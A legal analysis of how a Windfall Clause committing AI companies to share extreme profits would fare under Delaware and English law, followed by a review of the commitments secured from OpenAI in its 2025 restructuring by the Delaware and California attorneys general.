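Directors of an ordinary corporation cannot defend the clause simply by saying that it is good for the world. In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should manage it for the benefit of the economy as a whole. He reasoned that most of Meta's investors also own shares in many other companies, so they could lose overall if Meta raised its own profits in ways that harmed the economy. The Delaware judge Laster (2024) dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the particular company they run.

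The ruling removes one possible justification for the clause. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies might well gain if a windfall payment kept the economy stable, but the signatory's directors can justify signing only by its effects on their own company. *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) describes how firmly Delaware judges now hold this view, and quotes a 2005 ruling that shareholders are the only group whose interests are "an end, rather than an instrument" of the corporation.

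A company can change this through its charter. In the Meta case, Laster noted that a company's founders can use its charter to state a limited purpose, restrict its powers or adjust its directors' duties. A year earlier, in a dispute between venture capital funds and a start-up's directors, he had explained that directors must pursue the purpose in the charter and "cannot pick another path simply because they prefer it" (Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*). If a charter made sharing windfall profits part of the company's purpose, directors who signed a clause would be pursuing that purpose. Investors would also have bought their shares knowing about it.

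Authorising the clause in the charter works best for a new company. An established one would need its shareholders to vote for the amendment, and they could later vote with the board to remove it. It would be sensible to authorise the clause in the charter but bind the company to the distributor in a separate contract, so that the debt would remain even if the charter provision were removed.

Public benefit status helps even without any special wording about windfalls. The directors of a public benefit corporation could count the good that the payments would do, so they would not have to find $207 billion of goodwill to justify them. Anthropic's stated benefit suits this purpose particularly well. The board would still have to consider what shareholders were giving up, and no court has yet assessed a promise this large. But for a leading AI company, the status probably turns a difficult case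 into a fairly comfortable one, though it would not oblige the directors to sign.

### A shareholder who sues years later

Shareholders may ignore a clause while a windfall looks remote, and if they object only when the first enormous payment falls due, they will probably be too late. The Court of Chancery applies a doctrine called laches, which bars claims brought after an unreasonable delay that harmed the other side. Judges give great weight to the time limit for similar ordinary claims, which is three years for breach of fiduciary duty. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the period starts with the wrongful act, even if the shareholder does not know about it.

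They rely on *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.* to show that each payment would not restart the limitation period. In 1986 Seaboard entered into a ten-year charter contract for seven vessels, allegedly for the indirect benefit of the people who controlled the company. Shareholders sued in 1990 and argued that the wrong was continuing because the contract was still in operation. The court disagreed, because any wrong to Seaboard occurred when the company became bound, and the payments after that were "legal obligations, not wrongs". A noisy factory, by contrast, commits a new wrong against its neighbours every day.

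On this reasoning, shareholders of a company that signed in October 2026 would have until about October 2029 to challenge the decision. A payment in 2036 would not let them bring a new claim. An amendment in 2035 might, because the directors would be making a new decision when the expected cost was much higher. The three-year limit is also a strong guide that judges can depart from in unusual circumstances, such as a debt of half a trillion dollars a year.

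Even a shareholder who sued in time and won might not be able to stop the payments. Delaware treats a threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm, so the decision on an injunction would depend on fairness, including fairness to the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the energy company El Paso, which agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan and not to look for other buyers. In 2012 a judge thought that shareholders would probably win their case against the deal. He still refused to issue an order that would have released El Paso from its promises but held Kinder Morgan to the merger, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms.

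In an earlier case, however, the board of the cosmetics company Revlon had promised a friendly bidder the right to buy valuable assets, and a fee if the deal failed. The court blocked both, partly because it thought the bidder had helped the board to shut out a rival. A distributor therefore has good reason to stay independent. If it negotiated the clause at arm's length, it would resemble Kinder Morgan, but a judge might have less sympathy for the contract of a foundation run by the chief executive's friends, which would look more like Revlon's bidder.

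### The Moelis case

A 2024 Delaware decision exposed a possible gap in the three-year limit. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most of its decisions. A pension fund with shares in the bank sued about nine years later. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the Court of Chancery held that the agreement was invalid on its face under section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of managing a company.

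A Windfall Clause might face the same objection. A careful distributor would want more than a promise of cash, and might ask for a veto over the sale of the company's AI systems, or over dividends paid before the company had met its obligations under the clause. If such terms took too much control away from the board, a court might find them void. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that laches, a defense based on unreasonable delay, can protect a voidable act, which is valid until someone successfully challenges it, but not a void one. A shareholder could therefore attack a void veto in the year of the first windfall, however long ago the company had signed.

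The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026. It held that the founder's rights were at most voidable and that the claim, which arose in 2014, was several years late, according to HSF Kramer (2026). O'Connell and Lagoumis write that to show a provision is void, a challenger must prove that the company had no lawful means of achieving the same result. A Windfall Clause should pass this test easily, because the law allows companies to make donations and a charter can limit what directors may do. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make late challenges of this kind harder in practice, which strengthens the argument from 2020.

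Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the appeal did not settle whether an agreement like the founder's is valid when a shareholder challenges it promptly. The judges also did not address the substance of section 122(18), a law Delaware's legislature passed soon after the 2024 decision. It allows a company to make contracts with current or prospective shareholders that restrict its actions or make them subject to someone's consent.

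A distributor that held shares, or was about to receive some, could use section 122(18) to defend its vetoes, but one that was only owed cash might not be able to. This is another reason to give the distributor a stake in the company, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed on other grounds. They recommend non-voting shares, because handing over control could oblige the directors to seek the best price for it. Like section 122(9), the new law covers only what the company has power to do, so directors could still breach their duties by using that power badly.

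A clause would still be most at risk in its first three years. A company might try to get through them by asking its investors to promise not to sue, but the 2023 start-up case shows the limits of such a promise. Venture funds had put almost $39 million into a company called Fugue. When a new investor led a rescue, the funds agreed not to challenge a later sale that met eight conditions. Fugue was soon sold for $120 million, and the funds sued anyway. Laster held that the promise was not invalid in itself, since it covered a specific kind of deal and the funds were sophisticated investors who understood it. But it could not protect the defendants from claims of intentional wrongdoing, so the case went ahead.

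A privately held AI company could ask its main investors for a similar promise, covering only a clause with a stated formula and a named distributor. This would be of little use once the company sold shares to the public. Laster thought even a narrow promise would probably be unreasonable if it restricted ordinary retail investors.

### Companies under other laws

Delaware law may not govern every likely signatory, and companies it governs now may reincorporate elsewhere. Lipton describes companies leaving the state after a series of controversial rulings, and the legislature changing important parts of Delaware law in response. A signatory that reincorporated in Texas would still owe what it had promised, but Texas law would govern its directors' later decisions about the clause, such as whether to renegotiate it.

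Chinese law has provisions that appear more favourable to corporate giving. Under Article 5 of the Company Law that took effect in 2014, companies were to "bear social responsibilities", and the 2016 Charity Law gave tax relief on donations of up to 12% of profits, with any excess deductible in later years. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that none of them is an expert in Chinese law and that the duty in Article 5 was aspirational and unenforceable. China has also revised the Company Law since they wrote. In any case, several of the country's largest AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. Directors there must act in good faith in what they consider the company's best interests, and a court will find a breach only if no reasonable director could have agreed with them.

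## Suing for payment: the clause under English contract law

A company that has signed a Windfall Clause may refuse to pay when the profits arrive. The distributor would then have to sue under whichever country's law the contract named. English law is a likely choice because Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is an English company, and businesses with no link to England often choose English law for international contracts.

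*England & Wales & Windfalls* examines how the clause would fare under English law and concludes that the remedies are too weak to stop a determined company from breaking its promise. It is part of an unfinished series, "Towards a Worldwide, Watertight Windfall Clause", by a law student who shelved the project in 2023. The case law partly supports the paper's conclusion, but it gives the distributor more help than the series suggests, especially once the company has earned the money.

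### Refusing to pay after the profits arrive

Suppose the company in the earlier example reports its $5 trillion profit for 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. In English law, a fixed sum that has fallen due is a debt. The distributor only has to show that the contract requires the payment and that the due date has passed. It doesn't have to prove what it lost or that anyone could have foreseen the loss. The formula and the company's accounts give an exact figure for this payment. The series set debt claims aside on the ground that windfall payments are too speculative, but that is true only of future payments.

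Losing in court would cost the company little more than paying on time. The judge would order it to pay the $488.12 billion with interest, plus most of the distributor's legal costs. In America each side normally pays its own lawyers, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a term that makes the company pay the distributor's. But even $1 billion in legal fees would be about 0.2% of the debt.

If the company thinks it has a 40% chance of losing in court, refusing to pay has an expected cost of about $195 billion, whereas paying costs the full $488.12 billion. This is an efficient breach, in which breaking the contract is cheaper than keeping it. Removing the advantage would require the company to owe $488.12 billion divided by 0.4, or about $1.22 trillion, whenever it lost.

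| Company's chance of losing | Expected saving from refusing to pay | Award needed to remove the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $293 billion | $1.22 trillion |
| 80% | $98 billion | $610 billion |
| 95% | $24 billion | $514 billion |

These figures leave out interest, legal costs, bad publicity and the anger of governments, all of which make default less attractive. A 40% chance of losing is also too low for a plain refusal to pay under a clear formula, though it is more realistic for a dispute about what counts as profit. And the company couldn't repeat the gamble every year, because a ruling on the contract's meaning would bind it in later years.

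The distributor can't solve the problem by writing $1.22 trillion into the contract. English courts won't enforce a penalty, a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2015 in two joined appeals, and in one it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time.

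An English contract may include some deterrence. But a creditor normally has a legitimate interest only in being paid, with compensation for the delay. A term that multiplies the debt by two and a half is therefore close to a textbook penalty. A moderately higher interest rate on late payments would be safer. American courts are generally stricter, since they ask whether the agreed sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss.

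### Selling the technology early

A company could also sell its AI systems a few years before they become hugely profitable. It would then never record a windfall or owe a large debt.

A 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury*, makes this harder to challenge. The buyers of three oil tankers had promised to pay deposits once certain conditions were met, but their own breach prevented the conditions from being met. The sellers asked the court to treat the conditions as fulfilled. It refused, and as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price* explains, this left the sellers with a claim for damages instead of a debt. The unanimous decision settled a long-debated point, according to Slaughter and May's *The Contract Prevails* (2025). The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that prevented its own windfall by selling the technology.

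American courts are more generous here, because they generally excuse a condition if the other side's breach prevented it from being met. But the distributor would still need a profit figure for the formula, so it would face much the same problem of proof.

English law places two separate limits on damages. Under *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a claimant can't recover for kinds of loss that the parties would not have had in mind when they signed. Lost windfall payments easily pass this test because they are the whole subject of the contract. Valuing them is harder. English judges estimate the chance that the windfall would have happened and award a corresponding amount, even if it was unlikely. The second limit is that they award nothing if the chance is no more than "remote speculation".

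For example, in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman missed the last stage of a beauty contest because the organiser didn't notify her in time. There were fifty finalists and twelve prizes, and nobody could say whether she would have won, but the court let her keep £100 in damages.

In the earlier example for 2026, where payments certain to begin in ten years were worth $2.07 trillion, a judge who accepted a 10% chance of a windfall would award about $207 billion, while one who considered a windfall remote speculation would award nothing. To prove the higher figure, the distributor would need the company's forecasts and test results, but executives could avoid putting their real expectations in writing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. This might make the records easier to search, but it wouldn't reveal what executives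 said in unrecorded conversations.

The distributor may recover more by waiting. Judges normally value a loss at the date of the breach, but they can consider later events. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a customer ended its hire of a ship almost four years early. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced the owner's damages because a war that began after the breach would have let the customer cancel anyway. The same principle should help the distributor if the buyer is earning trillions from the technology by the time of the trial.

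English law allows six years to sue on an ordinary contract and twelve on a deed, a more formal document that the parties sign before witnesses. If the company sold its technology in 2027, a distributor with a deed could see what happened and still sue as late as 2039. Delaware allows the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 to agree on a period of up to twenty years.

A Delaware case is also encouraging. SIGA Technologies broke an agreement to negotiate a licence for its smallpox drug, whose commercial prospects were uncertain at the time. In 2015 the state's highest court upheld damages of $113 million. American courts usually require claimants to show with reasonable certainty that they lost profits, which can be harder than showing the chance of profit required in England. But the Delaware judges were willing to consider later events, and to resolve doubts about the amount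 against SIGA because it had broken its promise deliberately.

### Ordering the company to keep its promise

Because damages for an early sale are so uncertain, the distributor would prefer specific performance. English judges have discretion over this remedy and won't grant it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise.

An ordinary promise of a gift isn't binding in England. England has no equivalent of the American rule that makes charitable pledges binding without proof of reliance, and promissory estoppel works only as a defence. In an 1885 case, a donor had pledged £20,000 to a church fund in five instalments and died after paying £12,000. The English court held that his estate did not owe the rest. A deed makes such a promise binding, but the recipient can sue only for money, not for specific performance.

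A promise of cash also seems to fail the usual test for a court to order performance, which is that damages must be inadequate, but *Beswick v Beswick* (1967) provides a partial answer. A coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week but soon stopped. The merchant's estate could sue on the contract but had lost almost nothing, so damages would have been tiny. The House of Lords instead ordered the nephew to make the payments. A distributor that passes all its money on to others is in a similar position to the estate, and is also owed payments that recur for years.

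A sale to an innocent buyer is a bigger obstacle. A court won't normally take technology from a company that paid for it without knowing about the clause, or order the seller to break its contract with that company. But it will act against a sham buyer. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man tried to get out of a contract to sell his house by transferring the house to a company he controlled, and the judge ordered both him and the company to hand it over to the original buyer. A genuine buyer that knew the sale would break the clause could also be liable for inducing a breach of contract.

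Stopping the sale in advance would be better. English courts will usually grant an injunction to enforce an express promise not to do something, but a company can transfer software rights almost instantly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests requiring a day's notice before the company exchanges its intellectual property for another company's shares. A day is enough for an emergency hearing but hardly enough to value the technology, so a month would be more useful. In return, the distributor would have to accept strict confidentiality.

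### Possible repairs to the contract

The contract could deal with sceptical judges by having experts value the lost windfall. English courts rarely overturn an expert's decision if the contract makes it binding. But the company would probably insist on including experts who doubted a windfall was likely. If three experts put the chance at 1%, 10% and 30%, the middle figure would give damages of $207 billion and the average $283 billion.

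The company will also know more than the panel. If its own staff thought a windfall was 80% likely but the panel settled on 10%, an early sale would let the company escape payments worth about $1.66 trillion, and the panel would charge it only $207 billion. Expert valuation is a useful improvement only if the company has to give the panel its internal forecasts.

A basis clause would record both sides' agreement that a windfall is more than remote speculation. English courts have held parties to agreed statements like this, mainly in disputes about what a bank told its customer. The clause could lead to enormous damages, but it seems unlikely to count as a penalty, because it sets no sum and the judge would award only the value of the lost chance. Because it sets no sum, it also wouldn't achieve much. A judge could accept that a windfall was possible and put the chance at 0.1%, which would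 reduce the damages to about $2 billion.

Real consideration is a more dependable solution. English courts don't ask whether a bargain was fair, and the House of Lords has accepted three chocolate wrappers as part of the consideration for a record. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that the distributor make a small payment or help with the company's other donations. Substantial work would be safer, because a judge with discretion might hesitate to order trillions of dollars in payments in return for very little. The parties should also sign the contract as a deed, so that the distributor has twelve years to sue.

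Publicity for the company would be a riskier form of consideration. The same post warns that if several companies advertised their clauses and urged rivals to join, Britain's competition regulator might treat this as anticompetitive coordination, which would make the clauses void. The post describes this as unlikely and suggests asking the regulator for an informal opinion first.

A company facing a huge payment might welcome such a ruling, even with a fine, but the fine could be as much as 10% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $5 trillion in profit and a 20% profit margin, that would be $2.5 trillion, or about five years of payments. Publishing the contract without campaigning for it would carry less risk and make it harder for a buyer of the technology to claim ignorance.

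The contract could also name specific performance as the main remedy, though English judges would not treat this as binding. Delaware judges give such terms considerable weight. Twitter relied on one in 2022 when it sued to make Elon Musk complete his purchase of the company, and he completed it before the trial. Courts in either place would be more likely to order specific performance if the contract promised shares that the distributor couldn't buy elsewhere, although under England's default rules, issuing them may require 75% of shareholders' votes.

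### Subsidiaries, dividends and asset sales

O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to look for ways around the clause and answered three of the obvious ones. Their answer on subsidiaries is the strongest. The clause counts the whole group's profits, so moving money between subsidiaries wouldn't reduce what the company owes, and the contract can also bind the parent company.

A sister company with the same shareholders is harder to deal with. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a signatory that transfers its technology to a sister company and then licenses it back at a price that reduces its own profits to zero. O'Keefe and colleagues would include the profits of affiliated companies when calculating what the signatory owes. This gives the right amount, but the signatory may have no money to pay it, and the sister company never signed the contract. Each company that holds valuable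 technology should therefore sign, and the contract should ban transferring the technology to any company that hasn't.

Their reply about dividends only partly resolves the problem. They point out that American companies must allow for their debts before paying dividends, and that English companies can pay dividends only from profits. Dividends also don't reduce what a signatory owes, because the clause counts profits before the company distributes them. But a company that denies owing anything might leave the debt out of its accounts and pay the money to shareholders during the lawsuit. If there was a real risk of this, the distributor could ask an English court to freeze the company's assets.

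The court can also reverse a payment made to keep money from someone with a possible claim, even if that person isn't yet a creditor. In 2019 the Court of Appeal applied this rule, section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, to a €135 million dividend that a company had paid its parent to protect the money from a future pollution bill. The rule also covers technology sold for much less than its value, but the distributor would have to prove both the low price and the reason for it.

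The third reply, on asset sales, doesn't work with the formula in the 2020 report. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling to a company not bound by the clause unless the buyer paid full value. Their example assumes that the clause takes two-thirds whether or not the assets are sold. If the assets are worth $3 trillion, shareholders get $1 trillion by holding them but only $800 billion by selling them for $2.4 trillion.

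With the illustrative brackets, however, the share owed depends on how much profit falls in each year. In the 2026 example, the company owes $207 billion under the clause, which leaves shareholders with $1.91 trillion of the expected windfall profits. Suppose the company instead sells half of its AI business in December and the other half in January, for $1 trillion each. With a world economy of $111 trillion, each sale stays just below 1% of GWP, so for each year the company owes only 1% of the amount above $111 billion, or $8.89 billion.

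If the company has no other profits and we ignore tax and inflation, the two sales cost it about $18 billion under the clause. Shareholders keep $1.98 trillion, roughly $70 billion more than if the company had kept the business, even though the buyer paid less than the business was worth. The distributor's expected income falls by more than 90%. Few buyers could raise $2 trillion in cash, but a government might, and another company could pay in shares.

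The company could also try to avoid the clause by exchanging a promising division for the buyer's shares and passing those shares straight to its own shareholders. If a majority owner privately believed the division had an 80% chance of producing a windfall, the distributor might have to prove that belief in court, along with the division's true value.

O'Keefe and colleagues also rely on the duty to perform contracts in good faith, which American law implies into every contract, though Delaware judges use it sparingly. English law has no such general duty. The parties can write one in, but in 2013 the Court of Appeal read an express duty as applying to only two areas of a contract. But in a more encouraging 2007 case, a High Court judge relied on a good-faith clause to prevent an early sale of land that would have deprived the other party of its commission. Such a sale is much like selling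 AI technology before a windfall.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract explain its purpose, include general and specific duties of good faith, and expressly prohibit the most likely forms of evasion. The prohibitions are the most dependable protection, because a judge can enforce them without deciding what the company intended. The paper also advises companies outside England not to choose English law.

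The contract could let the company sell assets only if the buyer takes on the clause or the company pays the distributor a fixed percentage of the price, say 10%, with any shares in the price valued independently. On the two sales above, the company would owe $200 billion, close to the $207 billion that the distributor expected to lose. The penalty rule should not apply, because the payment would be an agreed charge for a permitted sale and not a punishment for breach. The distributor would also not have to prove that a windfall was coming, although it would still receive less if the assets sold for too little.

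## Attorneys general and charitable purpose: OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

A Windfall Clause binds only a company that signs it. OpenAI had a duty to the public because its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, whose assets had to serve a charitable purpose. When OpenAI wanted to restructure for investors a decade later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore demand changes without any earlier contract. They won substantial commitments on safety and control of the company, but almost nothing on how it shares its profits.

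### Why a charity can't hand its assets to investors

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) cites a 1963 Delaware case under which a charitable corporation may not divert property to anything outside its charitable purposes. When a charity closes, federal tax law also requires it to pass its remaining assets to another charity or to a government.

A charity can do business with private buyers if it gets a fair price. If it sells a building worth $100 million to a director's own company for $60 million, it loses $40 million and has no shareholders to complain. The attorney general can investigate, object before the sale closes, or sue the directors afterwards to recover the money, and in a serious case can also ask a court to remove them. Delaware's attorney general does this on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity",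 according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

When a charity can no longer carry out its purpose, a court can redirect its assets under a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". If a charity holds money for treating smallpox, which has been eradicated, a judge might redirect the money to another infectious disease but not to a concert hall. The attorney general takes part in the case and can oppose the charity's proposed new use.

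### OpenAI's purpose and the test for changing it

OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, gave its purpose as "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The certificate also said OpenAI would seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". By 2020 the certificate gave OpenAI's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

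The 2020 certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, quotes the wording at length.

In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), nonprofit-law scholars Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz explained the test for changing a charitable purpose. A court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one.

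OpenAI's purpose was lawful, and nobody had shown it to be impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, but OpenAI said it had too little. The only argument OpenAI could still make was that its purpose was impracticable, because investors would not pay for enough computing power while a nonprofit was in charge. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that OpenAI's purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI.

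Their reply is persuasive, because the certificate let OpenAI pursue its purpose in several ways. It could fund other people's research or support work on safety policy, so a shortage of capital would rule out one method without making the purpose impracticable. A judge might still have been somewhat sympathetic to the argument that an AI laboratory needs to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out.

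The purpose clause is better at stopping a charity from giving away its assets than at making it share a particular sum. Aprill and colleagues point out that the clause includes no easily measurable test, such as whether the business regularly passes its net income to the nonprofit.

### From the first plan to the October agreements

From 2019, OpenAI raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed moving the whole business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would lose control and instead fund charitable work in "health care, education, and science". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

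Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and public-interest lawyers, argued that a fair price would not make the plan lawful. In *An Open Letter* (April 2025), the campaign said that nonprofit control over AGI was so important to the mission that the directors would breach their duties by giving it up. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month.

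In May, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. But ten days later it rejected the coalition's wider case. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

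Both offices accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, owns about a quarter of its shares, and holds a warrant for more. The foundation kept its purpose and the company adopted the same one. OpenAI could therefore say that it was not changing its purpose, and no judge ruled on whether that purpose had become impracticable.

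### What OpenAI promised

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed. The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so most of its commitments have no end date.

| Commitment | Who must act or decide | How long it lasts | Notice to California |
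|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Foundation | While it holds Class N shares | 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or materially weaker Class N rights |
| Approve a sale of the company or its material assets, most new voting shares, and changes to the stated mission or governance guidelines | Foundation | While it holds Class N shares | 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or mission |
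| Have the same mission as the foundation | Company | No end date | 21 days before the foundation agrees to a change |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 | Company | No end date | None |
| Consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on safety and security | Company's directors | No end date | None specified |
| Approve safety decisions and, if necessary, halt releases | Foundation's safety and security committee | No end date | Advance notice of material changes to its authority, with no set period |
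| Keep the committee's chair off the company's board but let the chair attend its meetings | Foundation and company | No end date | None |
| Provide research, AI models and staff free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them | Company | Until the foundation agrees in writing to end it | None |
| Have another director who serves only on the foundation's board | Foundation | Due within one year | None |
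| Have a majority of independent directors, independent committees and conflict-of-interest rules | Company | No end date | None |
| Report publicly on progress toward the mission | Company | At least once a year | None |
| Meet the attorney general's office | Foundation directors twice a year, senior company staff quarterly | No end date | Agenda agreed beforehand |
| Train directors who serve on both boards | Foundation | Every year | None |
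| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI | No end date | None |
| Keep both headquarters in California | Foundation and company | No end date, but subject to directors' duties | 21 days before the foundation agrees to a move |
| Pursue the charitable purpose and follow fiduciary duties | Foundation's directors | No end date | None |

Jennings issued Delaware's document, a "Statement of No Objection", after securing similar commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) matches most of the Delaware document's paragraphs to California's, and the rule on safety decisions has nearly identical wording in both. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

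The 21-day notice doesn't give California a veto. If a complete notice arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, the state treats it as filed on Monday 8 March, and the foundation may consent from Monday 29 March. The attorney general's office would have three weeks either to persuade OpenAI to wait or to ask a court to intervene, whereas Delaware's review of the 2025 restructuring took more than a year. California gains some time because the 21 days don't start until the notice is complete, and it can charge the foundation for the experts it hires to review the transaction.

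The list of events that require notice also has gaps. It includes a change to the company's mission but not a change to the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. OpenAI would probably breach the memorandum by deleting that rule, but it could argue that it didn't have to notify California first. The memorandum also lets the foundation's board decide to give up the foundation's Class N shares, and the list omits that decision. A court would very likely treat it as a change of control, but the memorandum should have said so explicitly.

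The company's other investors share the foundation's power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also dismiss a director, although the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% stake against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The foundation would also choose the replacement. These rules give the foundation fairly strong protection for now, but that protection will weaken if new share sales dilute its stake.

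### If OpenAI breaks the agreements

The memorandum doesn't set a fine for a breach or provide for reversing the restructuring. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California has a good argument that the memorandum is a binding contract, because Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's commitments. The state would struggle to show how much money it lost from a missing report or a cancelled meeting, so an order to comply would be a more natural remedy than damages.

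If the safety committee told the company to delay a model and the company released it anyway, the foundation could sue under the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or dismiss the company's directors. If the foundation did neither, California could sue it under the memorandum, and Delaware could sue the foundation's directors for failing in their duties. It is less clear whether California could use the memorandum against the company, because the memorandum defines "OpenAI" to include the foundation's subsidiaries but names only the foundation and the attorney general as parties.

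Shareholders might also be able to sue to enforce the mission, because it is in the company's charter. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that they would need to hold at least 2% of the shares. At the company's valuation of about $500 billion in late 2025, that was about $10 billion, so only very large investors could sue. Under Delaware law, the threshold drops to $2 million in shares once a public benefit corporation lists on a national stock exchange.

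The attorneys general would have a harder case if the committee never asked for a delay. They would have to prove that directors put money ahead of the mission, and minutes rarely record such a motive. Not For Private Gain suggests requiring the committee to write down its reasons when it makes important safety decisions. That would help, although directors could still write their reasons with a future lawsuit in mind.

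California's remaining option is to revive its original objection. Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI misled him, the state could try to reopen the whole transaction. But investors have since relied on it. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the Japanese company SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months later. A judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring at the expense of investors who had done nothing wrong.

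### Almost nothing on sharing benefits

Most of the commitments concern safety, control or supervision. California's memorandum doesn't require the company to pay the foundation any share of its profits, and it doesn't set a minimum that the foundation must spend on the public.

The clearest transfer of value is the company's duty to provide the foundation with research, AI models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. This support could be valuable to a charity working on medicine or AI safety, but it gives nothing directly to members of the public.

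The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include "broadly distributed benefits". Not For Private Gain considers this an important concession, mainly because the Charter also contains OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and start assisting it. The campaign acknowledges that this promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The same is true of the principle of sharing benefits, which also specifies no amount or deadline.

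OpenAI separately announced that the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The memorandum includes neither this sum nor a timetable for spending it, and it states that it contains all the terms the parties agreed to. If the foundation spent less, California could not sue under the memorandum for the difference.

Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative formula, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488.12 billion that year. OpenAI would owe nothing in cash on the same profit under the October agreements. The foundation would become much richer as a shareholder, but the company could reinvest all of the profit and pay no dividend. An attorney general might argue that the foundation's directors were neglecting its purpose by leaving such wealth unused, but would have no agreed figure to enforce.

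OpenAI's earlier structure gave the nonprofit a right to all returns above the investors' cap, which was close to what Bostrom first proposed. The restructuring removed that right. Not For Private Gain says it would be good if the foundation's shares and warrant were worth about as much as its old rights, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to compare the two.

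Because attorneys general protect only what a charity already owns, they could insist that the foundation receive a fair price for giving up the capped structure. They had much less basis to demand that a profitable company make regular payments to everyone in the world.

### The critics and the replies

Chan Loui and Horwitz had suggested three conditions under which the nonprofit might give up its role as OpenAI's parent. It should receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control. More than half of its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. The nonprofit's work should include monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI.

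The October agreements come closest to meeting the first condition. The foundation's stake was larger than the one reported that January, and Delaware hired its own financial adviser. The safety committee partly meets the third condition. The agreements fall well short on independence, because all but one of the foundation's directors initially also served on the company's board, and that board decides which of its own members are independent.

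Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, rejected the settlement altogether. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, partly because it doubted that it could supervise him. But he returned within days after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which supports Weissman's view that the nonprofit doesn't control the business in practice.

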